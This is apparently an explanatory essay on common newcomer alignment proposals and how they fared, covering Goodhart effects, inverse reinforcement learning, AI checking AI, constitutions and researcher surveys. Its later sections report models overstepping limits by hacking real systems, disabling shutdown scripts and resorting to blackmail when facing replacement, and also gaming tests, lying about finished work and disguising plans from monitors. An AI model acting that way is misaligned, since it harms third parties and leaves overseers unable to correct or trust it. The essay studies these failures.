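| Answers to pick from | Chance that at least one contains a trick | Average quality of the most approved answer |
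|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Quality rises at first and then falls back to average, because with enough answers to choose from, the highest-scoring one is the one whose score is most inflated by error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If errors in the measure are heavy-tailed and unrelated to quality, increasingly strict selection eventually returns quality to its starting level. If they are instead light-tailed, like those of a bell curve, quality can keep rising without limit.

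Developers who use RLHF usually penalise a model for straying far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty does not guarantee better answers when the predictor of human ratings makes heavy-tailed errors. A model could answer as before almost every time but very rarely give an answer that the predictor vastly overrates. Its average reward would be very high and its penalty close to zero, but its answers would be no better overall.

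Quality can also fall below its starting level. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that when a measure's errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, the top-scoring options can get worse as their scores rise. They suggest that even if a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with what people want, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. In their worst case, the size of the extreme errors depends on quality. If bad answers can be far more persuasive than good ones, perhaps because a liar doesn't have to stick to the facts, strict selection will favour the bad ones, and average quality can fall without limit.

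A trade-off between quality and persuasiveness would have a similar effect. A student revising an essay may at first make it both more accurate and more readable. Once the easy improvements run out, working on style leaves less time for checking facts, and if the marker mostly notices style, accuracy will suffer. A developer who carefully checked a sample of persuasive answers could discover whether they were usually worse, but might miss rare tricks or a trade-off that appears only under optimization pressure.

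The newcomer can reply that errors in real systems may be harmless. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two openly available models that predict human ratings. On 16,000 chatbot answers, one model's scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that its errors were too. But the proof that quality keeps rising also requires errors to be unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues thought this was probably false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that requirement and found that this did not change the nature of the effect when both quality and errors were light-tailed. Developers can also cap the reward so that it has no heavy tail.

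El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval rose but correctness barely changed, which looks more like the weak form.

### "Let it learn our values by watching us"

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Wentworth says theorists tend to reinvent, is appealing because people constantly reveal something about their preferences and would not have to put them into words.

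People make mistakes, which makes it hard to infer what they want from what they do. A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person using a reward, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which covers everything that turns those values into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and the paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

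In the most extreme case, a perfect maximiser of a reward acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of its negative. If cake is worth 1 and soup 0, a maximiser chooses cake. If cake is worth −1 and soup 0, a minimiser, who always takes the lowest value, also chooses cake. The two act the same in every possible situation, so watching them for longer can't tell them apart. Asking them what they want can't either, because answering is also behaviour and both would give the same answer. An AI that picked the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour would work against everything that person cares about.

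Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, does not break the tie either. Armstrong and Mindermann show this for simplicity measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that the person values nothing and just happens to act this way, or that she values doing exactly what she does at each moment and so never makes a mistake.

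A sensible explanation has to be longer because it must describe human error in detail. In one experiment, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would have to specify the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part informally and call it a conjecture.

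Their result does not rule out learning values from behaviour. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational, which do not come from observation alone. One might be that chess players usually try to win. The best reply to the theorem is therefore to build some of these assumptions into the AI and let it learn the rest from data. The designers then have to choose the assumptions, and a bad choice could make the AI very confident in the wrong values.

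Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind Wentworth's own first idea, gives the human a more active part. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues identify two faults in the simpler method. A robot that adopts a person's reward as its own might want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she doesn't explain her steps or show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. In their version, the human and the robot play a game in which only the human knows the reward but both are scored by it. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

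In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If only her own output mattered, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own output is worth only 1.00, but a robot that infers she values both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 from her own output to gain about 4 from the robot's.

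The game makes the strong assumptions that the human knows exactly what she values and that the robot starts with accurate beliefs about what she might value. The best solution also requires the two to coordinate perfectly in advance, or the robot may miss the hint. Finding that solution can take enormous computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The robot still needs an account of how her choices relate to her values, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it cannot get this just by watching her. The off-switch game is a simple case of the same framework, so the problems that Neth and Carey found there apply here too.

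### "Have another AI check it"

The usual objection to having one AI check another is that people then have to trust the checker, and whatever made them doubt the original AI is also a reason to doubt the checker. Adding a third AI to check the second raises the same question. The proposal seems natural, especially when the work is too difficult for people to check themselves, because companies hire auditors and journals use referees.

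The objection as stated is too strong, because a checker can be useful without being fully trustworthy. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

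Even a moderate overlap in failures makes combining safeguards much less effective. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a single shared cause, all ten fail together about 5% of the time, and adding another ten would make almost no difference. The question for the newcomer is therefore whether the checker will fail in the same circumstances as the AI it checks.

Dung and Mai think a condition that defeats one alignment technique might often defeat others too. They compared seven techniques against seven such conditions, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities, collusion between AI systems, and a system that pretends to be aligned during training. The technique closest to the newcomer's idea is to train one AI on ratings from another. They judge that six of the seven conditions could defeat it, and that only its low cost counts in its favour. Five of those six could also defeat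 training on human ratings, so combining the two techniques might protect against much less than one would expect.

Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument, and they describe their analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain. Two techniques with the same weakness will not necessarily fail on the same occasion. For example, two checkers might both be open to deception without the same lie fooling both. Dung and Mai also find that the weaknesses of some techniques overlap much less. They suggest combining debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, with methods that detect and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

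The best reply to the objection about trust is that checking can be much easier than doing. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them together to check the answer. For tasks like this, a simple program can check the work of a very capable AI, so nobody has to trust a second AI. But checking whether a business strategy is sound may take almost as much skill as devising it. Dung and Mai count this difficulty among their seven conditions, and they think it could cause four of the seven techniques to fail, including debate and both kinds of rating.

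Debate is partly meant to make checking easier, since each AI has a reason to point out the other's errors and the judge only has to compare the two. Researchers have proved that, under idealised assumptions, an honest debater can win even against a much stronger opponent. The judge must still be able to follow the argument, and the debaters must not collude. A newcomer could make the original proposal much stronger by naming a task whose results are easy to check, or by explaining why the checker would not share the other system's faults.

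### Missing facts and ways of thinking

Nobody has tested which of these arguments newcomers find hardest to accept, but their content gives some indication. The argument about switching off an AI mostly supplies one missing fact, that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a survival instinct. Russell's remark about the coffee is enough to explain this. Someone who understands it will probably stop suggesting better-hidden buttons and start asking how to build an AI with no reason to interfere with its button. The argument about shared failures also supplies a fact, which many people already know from everyday examples such as two alarms that both go silent in a power cut because they share a power supply.

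Approval is a harder case because almost everyone already knows that people can be fooled, and someone who knows this may still suggest a larger panel of judges. The newcomer has to give up the expectation that a measure which has tracked quality so far will keep tracking it however hard a system pushes to raise the score. In the example with the tricks, the same measure works well with 100 answers and is useless with 10,000.

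Learning values by watching people probably requires the biggest change. People see intentions in one another's actions so readily that they hardly notice they are inferring them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which seem simple to people who have them but are very complex to program. A newcomer can follow every step of their proof and still feel that, with enough examples, an AI would work out what people meant.

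## What happened when the same ideas were tried on real models

Developers have since tried several of the newcomers' proposals on real models, and some are now standard practice. The results help separate useless proposals from merely incomplete ones, though they come from systems that people could still test and correct.

### Human feedback

In 2017 a project by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed both the main attraction of human feedback and the main objection to it. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and after about 900 choices the robot could do one. But when the team tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it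 only appeared to be grasping it.

OpenAI later used the method on language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed in November, and nearly all deployed chatbots have since been trained partly on human ratings or on a model's predictions of them. Two months before ChatGPT came out, Wentworth had put human feedback on his list of newcomers' ideas.

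Flattery is the best-known failure of chatbots trained like this. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the flattering model again. If raters share that preference, training on their ratings will teach a model to flatter, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

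Models also pretend to have finished work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, cites measurements from impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Human ratings can't be the only cause, because companies also reward models for passing automatic tests. These tests are proxies too, and a model can pass them without doing the work.

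The researcher who objected to approval training was therefore right about how it goes wrong, but it also produces a lot of good work, as the newcomer said. If a critic had talked companies out of trying it in 2017, they would have lost one of the most useful methods in the field.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

The idea Wentworth heard most often was to train an AI to help align AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where they set AI agents to work on ten failures in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included flattery, stating known falsehoods under pressure, making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

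Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how well it worked. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five tests.

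Each test measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by exploiting a single weak test.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their top method for each also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them also did better than untrained models on almost every failure in open-ended audits, in which another AI invents new situations and tries to provoke the bad behaviour.

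The improvement was often partial, however. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The best methods may also have made the models worse at following precise instructions. In the version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's website, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report drops in this ability for all ten failures, of 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten would occur by chance. The check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

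For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost abilities.

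The contest between researchers and agents was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 they had tried and scored. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also favours methods that scored well by luck. A researcher with the same 150 attempts might have done much better, but few people would pay for that experiment, because a researcher costs $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent.

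In a second comparison, more relevant to research taste, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and give it a fair try before they could change or abandon it. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups still depended on human research, because they read the same published literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they tried this only once.

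Choosing a promising direction is a large part of taste, but it made no visible difference here, probably because feedback came quickly. An agent that learns within an hour or two whether a method works can recover from a poor first choice much more easily than someone who needs a year to find out. We may therefore learn little from this result about the value of taste in slower research.

The agents' ideas converged, much as the contest entries had. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, so repeated proposals may not always come from a misconception. When they required two more agents to submit only methods that a language model judged novel, the winning methods did much better in the audits on power seeking but worse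 on flattery.

An AI monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor could detect, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to hide it.

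They also tried something closer to the newcomer's hope that each generation of AI might align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, so the scores may make the resulting model look better than it was.

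### Failures that nobody can score

Chen and colleagues call a failure "well-characterised" if researchers can already define and measure it. They used only models that showed the failure in tests and had clear room to improve. These criteria exclude new failures that nobody has thought to test for, very rare ones, and those that appear only after days of work. They also exclude a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because its scores would leave the agents nothing to improve. The vault problem doesn't qualify either, because no one can directly mark the reporter's answers without knowing whether the diamond is there.

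Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research is like this. Someone has to decide how well a good result on an honesty test predicts honesty in real use, and then estimate whether a new model is safe by combining many such results, which may share the same mistaken assumptions. People make systematic errors in these judgments. Agents that learn from people's approval would tend to make the errors that people overlook, which is the old objection to approval training applied to research papers. The agents might also make mistakes unlike human ones, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test.

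This could happen even if the agents were not trying to sabotage anything. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected errors, so the fair comparison is with what people would have produced. Their claim that agents would do worse rests mostly on argument rather than measurement, though a little evidence supports it. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model solved some software tasks that no earlier public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

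The newcomer's proposal now works for a useful class of problems, but it has not yet been shown to work for the problems that first made researchers sceptical.

### Written principles and good character

Some newcomers suggest raising an AI like a child. Developers use a more technical version of this idea. They write down the principles or character they want and train the model towards them. In 2022 Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. An AI, instead of a human rater, then uses the principles to choose the better of two answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, with reasons for the values it wants them to have.

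The usual objection is that upbringing works on children because they are born with social instincts, such as feeling distress when others do, and nobody has built these into a language model. Training on principles may only teach the model what a good character would say. Supporters can reply that the model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about good and bad conduct, so the training has much more to build on than critics assume.

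Recent results give some support to each side. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Few safety methods have produced such a large drop, but some serious cases remained. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes nobody is testing it.

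Anthropic's own models have had failures outside the laboratory. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises without their usual cyber safeguards. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, even though a model that believed its instructions would have had some excuse.

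A separate incident is harder to attribute to a faulty set-up. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

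Nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because a hacking challenge requires behaviour close to the forbidden kind and the safeguards were off. After the four earlier incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, so it relied on another of the newcomers' proposals, having one AI check another. An earlier AI-assisted search had missed an entire set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident.

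We can't tell from these incidents how much training in principles helped, because none of them included a comparison model without that training. They do show that a model can behave well nearly all the time and still act against its principles when a task conflicts with them strongly enough.

### Shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown script and carried on, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. In other experiments that year, Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Many of the models sometimes resorted to blackmail.

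Some researchers see in these tests an early form of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, while others think the tests create it. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined Palisade's set-up and argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. In later experiments, Palisade also found that wording mattered a great deal, but some models still interfered after being clearly told not to.

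Bostrom's argument never required a wish to survive, so it still applies to a model that disables the script only to finish its task. A better objection is that the model was given conflicting instructions. If it stops as soon as someone tells it plainly that stopping comes first, it is behaving, at least in that test, as Thorstad thinks a system that cares about people's wishes would.

METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed leading companies' agents in 2026. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, although it had seen many cases of egregious action to complete a hard task. This is consistent with the view that current models overreach to finish the task they are given. A model with longer tasks and more ways to interfere could do more damage without any new motive.

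The off switch still works as a safeguard on current systems, and the tests give designers a reason to keep it out of the model's reach. It is much less clear how a model would respond if it could really defeat the switch, because the model may recognise a staged scenario as a test.

### Solutions and research topics

In one of the leading replies to Wentworth's list, a commenter wrote that the ideas on it were reasonable directions for someone who wanted to work on the open problems they raise. The problem was that newcomers offered them as solutions when each was an entire research topic.

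A solution specifies what to build and gives a reason to expect it to work. "Train an AI to find problems in another AI's plan" does neither. Someone still has to decide how to reward the critic when people can't tell a real problem from an invented one, and what to do if both systems miss the same problem. Each answer gives a different proposal, and a counterexample to one may not apply to the others. For instance, the contest organisers could find counterexamples to particular ways of training a reporter, but that did not show that nobody would ever train an honest one.

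This explains how an idea can turn out well even when an expert's objection to it is correct, as with human feedback, which is used to train almost every chatbot despite an unanswered counterexample. It also suggests that asking newcomers which version they mean and how it deals with the known failure is better than telling them "that won't work".

The distinction can be too generous, though. Almost any idea can escape refutation if its supporters call it a topic, and some topics never produce anything useful. Wentworth might also reply that people have limited time, so an idea that looks unlikely to work deserves little of it, whatever it is called. A topic is worth pursuing if it produces methods that researchers can rely on, and an assessment of a leading company's models gives some idea of how far these topics have progressed.

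### METR's review of Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm if they were.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

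The review supports the commenter's distinction. Anthropic uses advanced versions of most of the ideas discussed here, including human feedback, written principles, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Yet the outside reviewers based the case for safety mostly on what the models could not yet do. If these methods amounted to a solution, the reviewers should have been able to base the case on them instead.

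Failing to verify a method is different from finding that it failed, and Anthropic's training may work better than anyone can currently demonstrate. The review was relatively lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not investigate for themselves. Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Limited access makes their doubts less decisive, but it is no reason to trust the training more.

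Safety that depends on limited capabilities also lasts only until models become capable enough. In June METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR reviewed the risks from AI that automates AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its argument, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

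A good record on current models is still useful. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 3 in 10,000. The calculation doesn't cover situations unlike the tests, such as one in which the model could disable its overseers and get away with it. Chen and colleagues' success on models 4.7 times larger is evidence that a method can keep working as models grow somewhat, but people were still able to check the larger models' behaviour.

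Experiments that deliberately weaken the overseer come closer to the case that worries researchers, in which the people in charge can no longer tell good results from bad. The hurried judges in Wen and colleagues' study were misled. The success of human feedback or automated research is good evidence that the idea is useful, but a newcomer who argues that it will keep much stronger systems safe needs a reason to expect it to work in that case too.

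## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

Many people who build AI systems for a living have never studied alignment. Beginners usually lack both technical skill and knowledge of the field's arguments, but these people lack only the second, so their reactions help to separate the effects of the two. If the repeated proposals came mainly from not understanding how AI systems work, machine-learning researchers should rarely make them.

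### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Five came by recommendation, and the other 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose the 92 at random, though participation was voluntary. The invitation email did not mention risks from advanced AI, so it should not have particularly attracted people worried about them.

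In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive and presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited. In Gates's example, the AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves information out of the memo they read before approving its work.

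Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the second argument called that one valid. These counts are on the high side because they include people who also called the same argument invalid. Since 58 people called the first argument invalid at some point, at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid in the same conversation, which a survey recording one answer per person would not show.

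The most common objection to the first argument was that people would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, although the remarks grouped under this objection were quite varied. Other researchers said that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either, that companies would test systems before releasing them, that designers would not choose such a goal, or that alignment need not be perfect. The most common objections to the second argument were that designers would avoid goals with this side effect, or that people or other AI systems would oversee the AI. Some researchers said that people could physically stop the AI, or could avoid telling it that it can be shut down. Seventeen people thought misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous, and seven said they would need to know what type of AI was coming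 before they could work on making it safe.

Several of these replies match the suggestions on the introductory sites, including trial and error, the off switch, and having one AI check another. Technical skill evidently doesn't stop people from making these suggestions. But the researchers were answering on the spot, and not every reply was naive. Someone who says that alignment need not be perfect may be thinking of something like defence-in-depth.

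The interviews also partly support the missing-knowledge explanation. About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the first argument, 30 had never heard of alignment, so hearing the argument once was apparently enough to persuade them. Acceptance was only moderately higher among researchers who had heard of alignment, at a little under two-thirds, compared with a little over half of those who hadn't. Many researchers therefore rejected the argument right after hearing it, which is harder to explain by a lack of exposure to it.

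Some of them disagreed with a premise. Researchers who thought AI would never become generally capable were less likely to accept either argument, and some told Gates that there was something special about human biology or creativity. A better explanation of the off switch would not change their minds. General ability might matter too, since researchers at higher-ranked universities more often accepted both arguments. However, that was one of many correlations, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and a university's rank is a poor measure of how well a researcher there reasons.

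Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new actions at work. Almost all of those 12 had never heard of alignment before. But a lasting effect didn't necessarily mean agreement. People who had accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect less often (45%) than the rest (about 60%). Gates did not ask what had changed, there was no comparison group, and some people may have wanted to be polite to their interviewer.

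Gates also debated with the researchers instead of just recording their views, and one person sorted most of their answers without a systematic second check. The interviews are better evidence of which objections come naturally to skilled people than of how common each objection is.

### A survey about the off switch

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts and turned the leading ones into nine statements. He then asked 111 people with machine-learning training or experience to rate their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most of the people he contacted had published at NeurIPS. One statement, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," was the newcomer's proposal in nearly its usual words.

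| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

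The academics' average on the off switch was very close to the neutral 3, so as a group they were undecided about whether it would work. Nearly all the safety researchers disagreed strongly, but the published percentages and averages imply that there were only seven or eight of them, most from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded Field's survey.

The statement also has no agreed right answer. A respondent might think of today's chatbots, which people can turn off, or of a much more capable future system. Anyone who can imagine one exception can easily reject the statement because of the word "always". Thorstad disputes whether the difficulty of shutting down an AI supports fears of catastrophe. A high score shows disagreement with safety researchers, which may or may not be a mistake.

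Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. This large gap is consistent with the missing-knowledge explanation, but the first group was only about 26 people, of whom about four agreed. It probably included the safety researchers. If seven of them were in the group and none agreed, the figure for everyone else who knew the term would be about 21%. That is still far below 41%, but it would be based on only about 19 people.

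In the survey, 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, so the abstract overstates the gap in knowledge when it says that only 21% had.

Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. About half of all respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, a thesis that predicts something similar.

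The safety researchers and the academics were also fairly close on that statement, but far apart on the off switch. This is some evidence against the idea that most of the disagreement comes from one missing fact, that a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown. Many academics seem to suspect that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, yet are unsure whether people could still turn it off. They may expect people to succeed. The wording could also explain why the two groups were close, because the statement said that the drives would emerge "spontaneously", and a safety researcher who thinks that self-preservation follows from having a goal might hesitate to agree.

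Field interprets the respondents as holding one of two broad views, of AI as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to believe that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. If beliefs go together like this, correcting one may have little effect, because the others still support it.

### Five minutes of reading

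Field had people rate the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the worry about alignment. Another was an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a control, a *WIRED* magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

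Random assignment makes this the only one of these studies that could show whether an argument changed anyone's mind. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was not statistically significant, and the vivid account did no better than the magazine article. This fits better with skilled people basing their answers on a broader picture of what AI is than with their simply not having met the arguments. If they had only lacked the arguments, reading one should have moved them, and those who read Russell should have moved more than the control group.

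The result is still weak evidence. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, and few five-minute readings have an effect that large. Only Russell's excerpt directly made the case about alignment, so the most relevant result comes from about 22 people. Participants also answered the same questions twice within minutes, and people like to be consistent. Education researchers who try to correct wrong ideas usually allow much more time.

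Some readers understood the argument but rejected its evidence. One complained of naive extrapolation from a graph, and another found only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". They may have needed something the readings lacked, such as a demonstration on a real system. Several of the researchers Gates interviewed said they would need examples from current systems before they would consider working on the problem, and fewer such examples existed in early 2022 than now.

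### Worry and vocabulary

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The link could equally run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it and learn the terms. This is almost certainly true of the fellows in his sample, who had applied to a programme on AI risk. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, and both may be true, since a slightly worried person who reads more may become more worried.

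Field emailed about 1,090 people and about 10% responded. He notes that researchers interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, and sceptics less likely. If so, confidence in the off switch among machine-learning researchers generally would be higher than 35%, and knowledge of the terms would be lower. Gates's interviews are less prone to this bias because the invitation concealed the topic.

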